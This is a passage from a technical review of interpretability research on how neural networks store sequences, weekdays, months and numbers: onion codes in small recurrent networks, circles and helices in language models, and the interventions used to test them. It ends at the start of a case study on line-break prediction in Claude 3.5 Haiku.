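The researchers trained $E$, a table with one vector per token, from scratch for the intervention. The scale $s_j$ depends only on the position, through four learned vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. The network's own weights stay frozen. In the two-dimensional example, changing the middle token of "a, b, a" to $a$ means adding $0.1\cdot(1,-1)$, which gives (1.11, 0), the state for "a, a, a". Changing the first token to $b$ instead means adding $(-1, 1)$, which gives (0.01, 1.1), the state for "b, b, a".

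At 64 dimensions, this intervention produced the right list 87% of the time. The practical ceiling is about 97%, the network's accuracy without any intervention. As a control, the researchers fixed both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could only rise by 1 at each position, and accuracy fell to 21%. The intervention's success therefore depends on how the scale changes with position. The control doesn't show that the change has to be exponential, because fixing both parameters at 1 also prevents the scale from declining linearly.

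Unlike DAS, this intervention copies nothing from a source run. The researcher specifies the current token and its replacement. Csordás and colleagues showed that an interchange intervention would give the same result. Suppose we decode both states into lists of tokens, swap the token at position $j$, and rebuild the base state from the new list. Everything except position $j$ cancels, leaving the formula above. The argument relies on decoding the state correctly, which they could do for about 98% of lists.

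They also checked whether DAS works at all in networks this small. They retrained the GRUs without feedback, so the networks received only padding tokens while outputting the list. A network can't easily remove the layers of an onion representation this way, because its input doesn't identify the layer it has just read. DAS found subspaces for neighbouring pairs in 95% of cases at 64 dimensions, compared with 1% in the networks with feedback. The method can therefore find pair subspaces in a space of that size when they exist.

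The check is less reassuring for single positions, where DAS scored only 0.37 at 64 dimensions without feedback (it reached 1.00 at 128). It is not very informative at 48 dimensions, because the search for pairs scored 0.18 and the network itself didn't learn the task well. The 64-dimensional network therefore provides the strongest evidence for the onion representation.

### Probes that peel

The researchers then trained several kinds of probe to read the whole list from the final state. The table gives the share of lists that each probe read correctly in 64-dimensional networks.

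| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP, predicting all positions at once | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU that doesn't see its own outputs | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU that sees its own outputs | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Peeling probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The peeling probe uses a small MLP to identify the dominant token, subtracts that token's vector at the scale for its position, and repeats. It does well on both kinds of network, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. The ordinary probes, by contrast, work on one kind of network and fail on the other.

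Accuracy jumped only when the probe could remove one token before decoding the next, as the hypothesis predicts. The flexibility of the probes alone doesn't explain this, because an MLP, which is a general-purpose nonlinear probe, did hardly better than the linear one. Csordás and colleagues concluded that it is impossible to decode an onion without feedback. That conclusion is too strong, because a large enough MLP could in principle compute the same answer as the peeling procedure, and the GRU probe without feedback read 86% of lists correctly when the networks had 128 dimensions. The probe results show that such a decoder is hard to train at small sizes.

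The onion intervention also isn't especially flexible. At 64 dimensions it learns 30 token vectors and four scaling vectors, a total of 2,176 numbers. A rotation of the same space has 2,016 free parameters, before counting the ones that assign coordinates to positions. At 1,024 dimensions the onion intervention has about 35,000 parameters and the rotation more than 500,000. Extra room to overfit is therefore not a plausible reason for the onion intervention scoring 0.87 and the rotation 0.00. The gates are useful evidence too, because the researchers could see them closing without training any map.

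### The onion intervention also works on large networks

In the bottom row of the first table, the onion intervention still scores 0.94 at 1,024 dimensions, even though DAS finds a separate subspace for every position at that size.

This happens because $s_j$ is a vector, so each entry of the state can shrink at its own rate. Suppose a network writes $a$ into two entries, with scales (1, 1) at position 1 and (0.1, 0.8) at position 2. The second vector is shorter and points in a different direction, and a linear method can use the change in direction. In the extreme case, $s_j$ is zero everywhere except in the entries that belong to position $j$, and the onion formula edits a linear subspace. The formula can't reproduce a gate that closes abruptly, but a mixture of fast and slow decay rates seems to get close enough.

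A high score for the onion intervention is therefore compatible with linear storage. The conclusion about the 64-dimensional network also depends on the failed searches for positions and pairs, the successful search in the network without feedback, and the gates that close in unison. The onion intervention scored only 0.41 in the 64-dimensional network without feedback, so it can at least fail when the code is different.

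Onions and subspaces also seem to be two ends of a continuum, since one gradually turns into the other as the entries' decay rates spread apart. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves the related result that two linear features can have vectors in almost the same direction, unless the vectors that represent features and the vectors that read them all have lengths close to 1. A very long reading vector could therefore linearly separate two onion layers that aren't quite parallel, but it would also magnify any noise. In the 64-dimensional GRUs, a linear probe read only 1% of lists, so any differences in direction were of little practical use.

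### How far capacity explains it

Csordás and colleagues attributed the onion representation to a shortage of dimensions. A linear code has to distinguish every combination of token and position. With 30 tokens and nine positions, there are 270 combinations (they say 300), but the space has only 64 dimensions. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, which it reuses at each scale.

This can't be the whole explanation. The 64-dimensional networks without feedback repeated the same lists perfectly with pairs stored in linear subspaces, so there was enough room for a linear code. Feedback made the onion representation usable, and the networks with feedback then learned it. Space does seem to have mattered more at 48 dimensions, where the networks with feedback repeated 95% of lists and those without it did poorly.

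Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, analysed the competition for space more carefully, for a different task. Their networks had to reproduce each input after a fixed delay of $k$ steps, so they always had to hold the latest $k+1$ inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which reviews this work, counts $d(k+1)$ combinations of feature and age for $d$ features. For 30 symbols and nine ages, this again gives 270.

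In the simplest of these networks, each step multiplies the state by the same matrix $W$ and adds the new input along a vector $w$, so that

$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W^{s} w\, x_{t-s}.$$

With only two units, the best solution is a $W$ that shrinks and rotates each input at every step, so that the input spirals into the origin. Sharma and colleagues then gave a two-unit nonlinear network five features of unequal importance. The network kept all five with no delay, three at a delay of one step, two at two steps, and only the most important one at longer delays. It either held a feature for the full delay or dropped it altogether.

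These networks aren't onions. Their largest input is the newest one, whereas an onion's is the oldest, and the analysis assumes that every feature has its own direction. The inputs are also real numbers, which rules out peeling because an onion can only store items from a known, discrete list. In the two-dimensional example, we could subtract the first token exactly because it had to be $a$ or $b$ at full size. If it could also be 1.01 times $a$, then (1.01, 0.1) might mean "a, b, a" or a slightly stronger $a$ followed by $b$.

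### A network that repeats English words

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for the same code in a network that repeats words rather than random symbols. The network was an LSTM, an older gated design with two 128-entry state vectors, a hidden state and a cell state. It was trained on the 30,000 most frequent English words, as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds), and could also repeat 97% of made-up words that follow English sound patterns.

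The researchers measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank along the word, as the onion hypothesis predicts. In three untrained networks of the same design, the size of the change stayed flat, so training had produced the decline. The direction of the change also depended on the phoneme's position. For the same phoneme, it was similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which each phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates as its position advances.

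They compared the hypotheses by replacing one phoneme at random, which usually turns a real word into something no English speaker would say. They also ran the edits in reverse, back to the real word.

| Intervention | Target is an altered word | Target is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
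| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

This reproduces the main contrast from 2024 with a different kind of network and data. Some of the errors probably come from how the network produces words rather than from the encoding. When the researchers left out targets containing three-phoneme sequences that never occur in the training words, the spiral's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.87.

The linear search did not fail as completely as the table suggests. When both the original and the target were real words, DAS scored 0.57 with one subspace per position and 0.70 with pairs (the onion and the spiral both scored above 0.99). Perhaps the network can correct a poor edit if the result is close to a word it has learned. Momeni and colleagues also don't report a check like the one from 2024, in which DAS succeeded on a similar network with a linear code.

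The evidence that position depends on size specifically is mixed. The most literal version of an onion, which multiplies a fixed vector by a single number for each position, scored 0.64 on altered words. A scale that changes linearly scored 0.66, and the original onion formula scored 0.65. A separate, unconstrained scaling vector for each position scored 0.77. So one number per position achieves most of what edits of this kind can, and whether the numbers follow an exponential curve hardly matters.

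The spiral's advantage is real but hard to interpret. Adding rotation to a decaying scale improved accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, while adding the same rotation to the onion scale lowered it from 0.65 to 0.62. The onion scale includes the decaying one as a special case, with $\beta = 0$, so the combined version could have matched the spiral, but training didn't find that solution. Gaps of several points between these formulas may therefore partly reflect how easy each one is to train. The drift in direction is better evidence for rotation because the researchers measured it without fitting any of the formulas.

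Editing only the LSTM's cell state worked about as well as editing both the cell state and the hidden state, while editing only the hidden state never worked. Someone who searched only the hidden state would therefore have got a null result for every hypothesis, linear or not.

Momeni and colleagues link the onion to the primacy gradient, an older idea in the psychology of memory that people hold the earlier items of a list more strongly. They also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people listening to sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next got smaller later in a word, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. This is only a correlation, and the recordings had too few repetitions to test for rotation.

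### Transformers and state space models

Csordás and colleagues studied only GRUs. They suspected that onions could also arise in transformers and in state space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, because language models handle an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. Later authors have sometimes treated this suspicion as a finding. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites the 2024 study for onion-like codes in "reduced-scale LLMs", which that study didn't examine. The list of counterexamples that Lee and colleagues compiled in September 2026 includes only one onion, the one from the GRU study.

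Onions are probably rarer in transformers. An onion suits a list that the network reads out in order, because reaching the fifth item means removing the first four. A transformer rarely needs to pack a list into one vector, since its attention layers can go back to the position of any earlier token. Normalization, which rescales the activation before each network layer reads it, may not be much of an obstacle to onions, because it changes the length of the whole vector but keeps the ratios between the onion's layers. For example, (1.01, 0.1) still has $a$ on the outside after rescaling.

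Transformers can use such a code. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a transformer with two attention layers can predict the next token from what followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens. In one version of the construction, an attention layer adds up the vectors of those $k$ tokens with weights in the ratio 1, 3, 9 and so on, weighting the oldest token most. For three tokens the weights are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. The sum identifies the exact sequence while using only as many dimensions as there are symbols. The network never has to extract the tokens one at a time, because it only checks whether two such sums match. As with the onion, precision limits how long the sequence can be, and the number of bits needed per parameter grows with $k$. The researchers built this network by hand to prove that it is possible, so the result doesn't show whether training would produce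 one.

The evidence from trained language models is more indirect. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests, as a working hypothesis, that in transformers with one common type of normalization, the length of an activation carries information about how deeply a word is nested in its sentence. Even if this is right, a length that encodes one quantity is much simpler than an onion, which stores several items in the same directions at different scales.

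*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that Falcon Mamba 7B, a state space model, recalls items from the beginning and end of its input better than those in the middle. An onion representation could produce the advantage for early items, but so could any memory that preserves what it stored first. Distinguishing these explanations would require editing the model's state one position at a time, as Csordás and colleagues did with the GRUs.

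## Observation and intervention in language models: days, months and numbers

There is little evidence of onions in pretrained language models, but these models do contain circles and helices. The best-studied ones represent days of the week, months and whole numbers. Researchers first plotted these shapes, then edited them while the model was running, and by 2026 had traced some of the calculations that the shapes seemed to explain. They found that the circle of months contributed little to the calculation.

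### Finding circles by clustering a dictionary

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and months of the year with a method that doesn't require specifying the feature in advance. They first worked out how a sparse autoencoder would represent a circle. Two directions can span the circle's plane, but then most points on the circle require both. Training penalizes each active direction, so the autoencoder will tend to spread many directions around the circle and use only a few for each point. Neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. A cluster of similar directions may therefore represent a single multi-dimensional feature.

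The search has three steps:

1. Group the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Run many activations through the autoencoder with every direction outside the group set to zero, and skip the activations that use none of the group.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and look for irreducible shapes in the resulting plots or with the separability and mixture scores.

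On artificial data with circles in two separate planes, this method recovered both circles almost exactly. Engels and colleagues then sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early language model, into 1,000 clusters. In three of the clusters, one each for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, the items lay in order around a circle. By score, these clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

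The days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B, where tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. The researchers inspected about 2,000 of Mistral's clusters by hand and found no other feature that was clearly irreducible. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether this kind of clustering misses them.

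The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active. That strength set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a ring.

### Replacing the circle during a run

To test whether the circles affect the output, Engels and colleagues used prompts that end "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is". The table gives the number of correct answers. Guessing would get about 7 weekday prompts and 12 month prompts right.

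| Model | Weekdays (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has clear circles and does no better than chance, so a model can have the shape without being able to calculate with it.

In the other two models, the researchers edited the activation at the token for the day or month. For "Monday", the edit works as follows:

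1. Keep the five principal components of the activations at that token.
2. Train a linear probe to turn those five numbers into the day's point on a circle of radius 1.
3. Set the probe's two outputs to the point for another day, such as Friday.
4. Replace the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts.

The last step removes other traces of Monday at that token, so the later layers can use only the two circle coordinates to determine the day. The number of days to add is at a different token and doesn't change. The new point comes from the label "Friday" rather than from a run on a Friday prompt, so this isn't quite an interchange intervention.

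The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the original answer and the new one, where a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In the early layers, editing the circle shifted this difference almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt containing the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

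Editing the circle also usually beat swapping all five principal components. This advantage can't come from extra information about the day, because the circle's plane lies inside the five-dimensional subspace those components span. But the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of Monday, while the circle edit averaged those traces out.

Two further tests support the circle more directly. At layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the activation over a grid of points inside and outside the circle, and the day the model ranked highest depended mainly on the angle. They also repeated the edit at layer 8 in the plane found by clustering dictionary elements. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe fitted to a circle, where a more negative number means a larger shift towards the new answer. When they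 applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the clustering plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted probe had almost no effect (0.03). The clustering plane therefore wasn't just a product of fitting a circle to these prompts.

All of these edits take place in a plane, so a linear subspace can hold enough information to change the day.

### Numbers as a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) applies a similar approach to three models adding two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

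They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360. The activations after the first layer contained patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, there was also a direction along which the activations rose in a nearly straight line. To describe both patterns at once, they wrote the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big],$$

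where linear regression finds the matrix $C$. Each cosine and sine pair is a dial that completes a full turn every $T$ numbers. With a single dial, the straight term stretches the circle into an ordinary helix, like a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark used four dials, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, that share one straight term. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

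### The Clock algorithm

A network can add on a dial by adding angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Take 27 + 36 as an example:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 36 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.2° | 129.6° | 226.8° | It is 63, or very close |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | 108° | It ends in 3 |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | It ends in 3 or 8 |
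| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the slowest dial, so a small error could turn 63 into 62 or 64, but the faster dials rule out those errors. The straight term can separate 63 from 163, which have the same angle on every dial.

Simply adding the two activations would not add the angles. The network needs something equivalent to

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

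which multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J does the sum in four stages:

1. It represents 27 and 36 as points on the helix, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both points to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix point for 63.
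4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that point into a high logit for "63".

They assigned components to these stages by replacing the components' outputs with fitted helices. 20 of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the MLPs' combined effect.

The model's mistakes fit this account too. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 about 74% of the time. An error of 10 leaves the three fastest dials unchanged, so only the slowest dial and the straight term differ between the right and wrong answers.

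Adding numbers along a straight line would require representing them very precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, added numbers along it, and rounded to the nearest possible answer. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

### How well the fitted helix replaces the real activation

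To test the helix, the researchers ran a sum with one number changed, such as 52 + 36 instead of 27 + 36. They replaced the activation at "52" with the fitted helix point for 27 and measured how much the logit for 63 rose. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for each method, for addition and five other tasks in GPT-J. Every replacement except the full activation uses eight or nine components or terms.

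| Task | Full activation | Helix | Dials only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

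For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the full activation. The polynomial has as many terms but does much worse, so the periodic terms matter. On three of the other tasks, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that GPT-J's number representations contain something that the helix leaves out.

PCA is the only linear baseline here, and stronger ones are possible. Unlike DAS, it chooses the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them. The helix spans at most nine dimensions (eight in practice, because the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number). A linear swap of that subspace could transfer the number without using the shape of the curve. The helix's advantage over PCA shows that its formula identifies useful directions, but it isn't evidence that linear interventions fail.

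The helix doesn't seem to fit well just because it is flexible. A helix that the researchers fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the output. One fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the other 20%. They also fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, and the numbers left out (3, 13, ..., 93) fell roughly where they should along the curve.

The third stage is the weakest part of the account. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the multiplication that would combine two helices into one, so they inferred the Clock algorithm from the MLPs' inputs and outputs. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J and Pythia, and suspected that Llama uses additional methods, perhaps because its MLPs, unlike those of the other two models, multiply pairs of numbers internally.

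### Months by way of ordinary addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The weekday and month circles seem well suited to calculation by rotation, and half a turn from August would also reach February, but the model doesn't use this method.

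They first applied DAS at the last token, where the model has to produce the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, linear subspaces for the starting month and for the number of months to add both had accuracy above 95%. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and a subspace for the answer reached 100%. Results were similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so the same MLP seemed to combine the inputs in all four tasks.

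The researchers then looked for the circle and found it throughout the model at the token for the starting month or day. At the last token, their probes didn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after DAS had found the answer there.

Patching between tasks showed what the answer's subspace contained. In one direction, the researchers copied the subspace's contents from an ordinary sum such as "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model works with ordinary numbers at this point, it should now answer "February" whatever the original question was. The model gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, it did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention.

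Patching in the other direction, from questions about months into ordinary sums, is more revealing because it tests whether the model had already reduced the sum to a month. If it had, 3 and 15 would have the same content, since both lead to March, but they produced different numbers. The model never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The extra 100 may appear because sums about months never reach 100, so the patch doesn't set the hundreds digit.

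When Llama gets a month question wrong, it has sometimes added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. For example, it may fail on "twenty months after October", but patching the activation from that question into an addition prompt often gives 30. Across the month questions that Llama got wrong, 63% of interventions produced the correct sum.

These results also show a limit of DAS. The subspace for "the answer month" had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although it contained a sum rather than a month. Swaps among questions about months can't reveal the mistake, because sums of 2 and 14 both give February. High accuracy therefore doesn't show which variable a subspace holds if two variables predict the same outputs on the test prompts.

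### The dials behind the sum

Feucht and colleagues next trained linear probes on ordinary addition to read sines and cosines of the sum. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These are base-10 periods, much like those of the number helix, and have no special connection to 7, 12 or 24.

They used the same probes to steer the model on the other tasks. For "four months after March", they turned the dials from 7 to 6, and the model's preference moved from July to June. To get this effect, they had to set the radius of each dial to ten times its usual size. The experiment shows that the directions affect the months task, but it is weak evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary use, because the activations were so far outside the normal range.

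Intervening on neurons is a more natural test. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, write strongly into the subspace for the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which responds with one period and writes to the dial with the same period. Two of them track whether the sum is even or odd, and without them the model's probabilities shift towards neighbouring answers.

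In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of these neurons receive the starting value through one set of weights and the amount to add through another, then multiply the results, as a Clock algorithm requires. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how Llama turns 14 into February, and they studied only addition questions in one model.

The 2024 interventions remain valid. They were made at the token for the starting day or month, where the circle does exist, and they showed that later layers can read the day or month from the circle. But later layers could get 8 from August with any arrangement of twelve distinguishable points, so the interventions couldn't show whether the model ever rotates the circle.

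### Is the weekday ring continuous?

Engels and colleagues suggested that the positions between the seven days on the circle represent intermediate times. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activations from layer 30. The early version lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday. They didn't test whether these shifts affected the output.

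Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested the idea in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the activation around this curve in equal steps at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output barely changed near each day's average and changed rapidly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was much smoother. They argue that this explains why earlier work, which steered along a fitted weekday curve at a late layer, saw gradual changes in behaviour.

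They also measured how sensitive layer 28 is to small changes at layer 2. Sensitivity dipped at each of the seven days, and the dips extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between days than at them.

| Model | Changes in any direction | Changes along the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 |
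| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 |

The contrast along the ring is large in two of the models, but the overall contrast is modest, and close to zero in GPT-2 XL. Part of the effect comes from the logits for the weekday names themselves, although a smaller seven-fold pattern remains when the researchers exclude those logits.

Step-like responses alone don't prove that the model stores seven separate states. Later layers could sort a continuous quantity into seven categories and produce much the same response. Low sensitivity tends to occur at activations that ordinary inputs produce, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reliably identify them. It is more informative to test whether any input produces an activation between two days, and whether moving the activation there has the effect an intermediate value should have.

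They first tried the time of day, with sentences that combined a clock time and a weekday. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane. In tests with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours. Day and hour therefore lie in nearly perpendicular directions, which is the arrangement that suits a linear swap.

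When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke rather than in the gap between the two, and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. If later layers use the radius as a measure of confidence, this is an example of the angle-and-radius encoding that makes linear swaps fail. Gupta and colleagues observed this but didn't edit the radius to test its effect.

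Finally, they took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first the activations seemed to fill the space between the days. The typical scatter for a single day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

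Part of the sideways shift lies in the weekday plane, so swapping that plane between two natural sentences also transfers some of the source sentence's context. Adding the difference between two days' averages instead would leave the context unchanged.

Together, these tests make it unlikely that the ring works as a continuous measure of time, at least in Llama. They don't rule out intermediate meanings, because every excerpt ended in the name of a day. The sample therefore excluded the "weekend" tokens that Engels and colleagues saw between Saturday and Sunday. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete, and that colours or other continuous quantities may behave differently.

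### Shapes that come from the text

If the month circle isn't there for calculating with months, the statistics of ordinary text offer another explanation. Suppose that two seasons have an association score of 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are neighbours and −1 if they are opposite. A model that represents seasons as vectors whose dot products match these scores can use (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn. These four points lie on a circle, although matching the scores doesn't require the model to calculate with seasons.

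Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved a general version of this for word vectors. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. When a table of scores has this symmetry, the principal components of the resulting vectors are waves around the year. The yearly wave is the strongest and produces the circle, while faster waves add ripples.

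When the association decays exponentially with distance and there are many evenly spaced values, the wave that repeats $n$ times a year has amplitude

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the association decays. The second wave is therefore always more than half as strong as the first. This gives a second explanation, besides ease of reading by weighted sums, for the up-and-down weave that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions.

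The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from a table of word co-occurrences in Wikipedia, and the months (excluding "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" depend on the season, and their associations with the months are enough to produce the circle. The proof covers only simple word-vector models, but its predictions also match the shapes in larger language models.

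Prieto and colleagues found the month circle in raw data, before training any network, by applying PCA to the twelve month columns of their word-occurrence table. The circle appeared in the first two components. Whether a network keeps the circle depends on how many dimensions it has. In a test with twelve artificial features that had similar cyclic correlations, small autoencoders arranged the features in a circle, larger ones mostly paired them in opposite directions, and one with twelve dimensions gave each feature its own direction.

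Modell and colleagues show that a feature's vectors trace a curve with the same geometry as the feature if each value has its own vector, the vectors change continuously with the value, and the similarity of nearby vectors depends only on the distance between their values. This means that distances along the curve are proportional to distances between the values. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the order along the curve matched calendar order with a rank correlation above 0.99.

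Text statistics can't explain every such shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. Its internal representations formed a map, although no two cities occurred together more often than any others. Keeping only the two map coordinates left accuracy at 93%, and removing them reduced it to 22%. The map exists because the network uses it to calculate directions. A model may also use a shape that does come from text statistics, so finding that origin doesn't settle whether the model uses it.

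### What each design can show

Four claims are easy to confuse here because each sounds like a slightly stronger version of the one before. Each claim needs a different experiment, and each experiment can give a misleading positive result for a different reason.

| Claim | Design that can support it | What else could give a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The shape exists | Cluster dictionary directions, plot activations, or fit a curve and check it on held-out values | A flat projection of many separate features |
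| The shape affects the output | Edit only the part of the activation that holds the shape | Any arrangement of points in the same subspace that later layers can tell apart |
| Points in between have a meaning | Find inputs that produce them, and check that moving there has the effect of an intermediate value | A blend of two neighbouring answers, if the edit is close to the output |
| The model computes with the shape | Patch where the calculation happens, into a task on which rival algorithms give different answers | A second mechanism that happens to give the same answers on both tasks |

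The weekday circle passes the tests for the first two claims. On the third, neither the time-of-day test nor the uncertainty test gave the result expected from a continuous ring. The evidence on the fourth comes from Llama-3.1-8B and favours base-10 addition. The number helix has better support than the weekday circle as part of a calculation, but its held-out tests used only whole numbers, and these studies did not check whether a point between 62 and 63 means anything.

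None of these shapes prevented a linear search from succeeding. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS found the starting month, the number of months to add and the result in subspaces of at most 16 dimensions. It was harder to determine what the subspaces contained, and a curved alignment map would not have solved that problem. Feucht and colleagues needed a second task in which 14 and February would lead to different answers.

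## A case study of one behaviour: counting characters to break lines

The weekday and month studies gave little evidence that a model calculates with the curves it stores. The best evidence comes from predicting line breaks. Many texts in a language model's training data, such as emails, scanned articles and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that continues one has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The model stores the number of characters in the current line on a curve, and finds the end of the line by rotating that curve against another.

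### One line of text

A language model receives each token as an arbitrary number that doesn't indicate how many characters the token contains. To place a line break, the model needs four quantities: the number of characters already in the line, the line width (the maximum number of characters allowed in a line), the number of characters left, and the length of the next word.

The main example is a short text with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called". Counting each word with the space before it, the lengths are 7, 5, 7, 7, 4, 5 and 7, which makes 42 characters and leaves 8. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 9 with its space, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 and fits.

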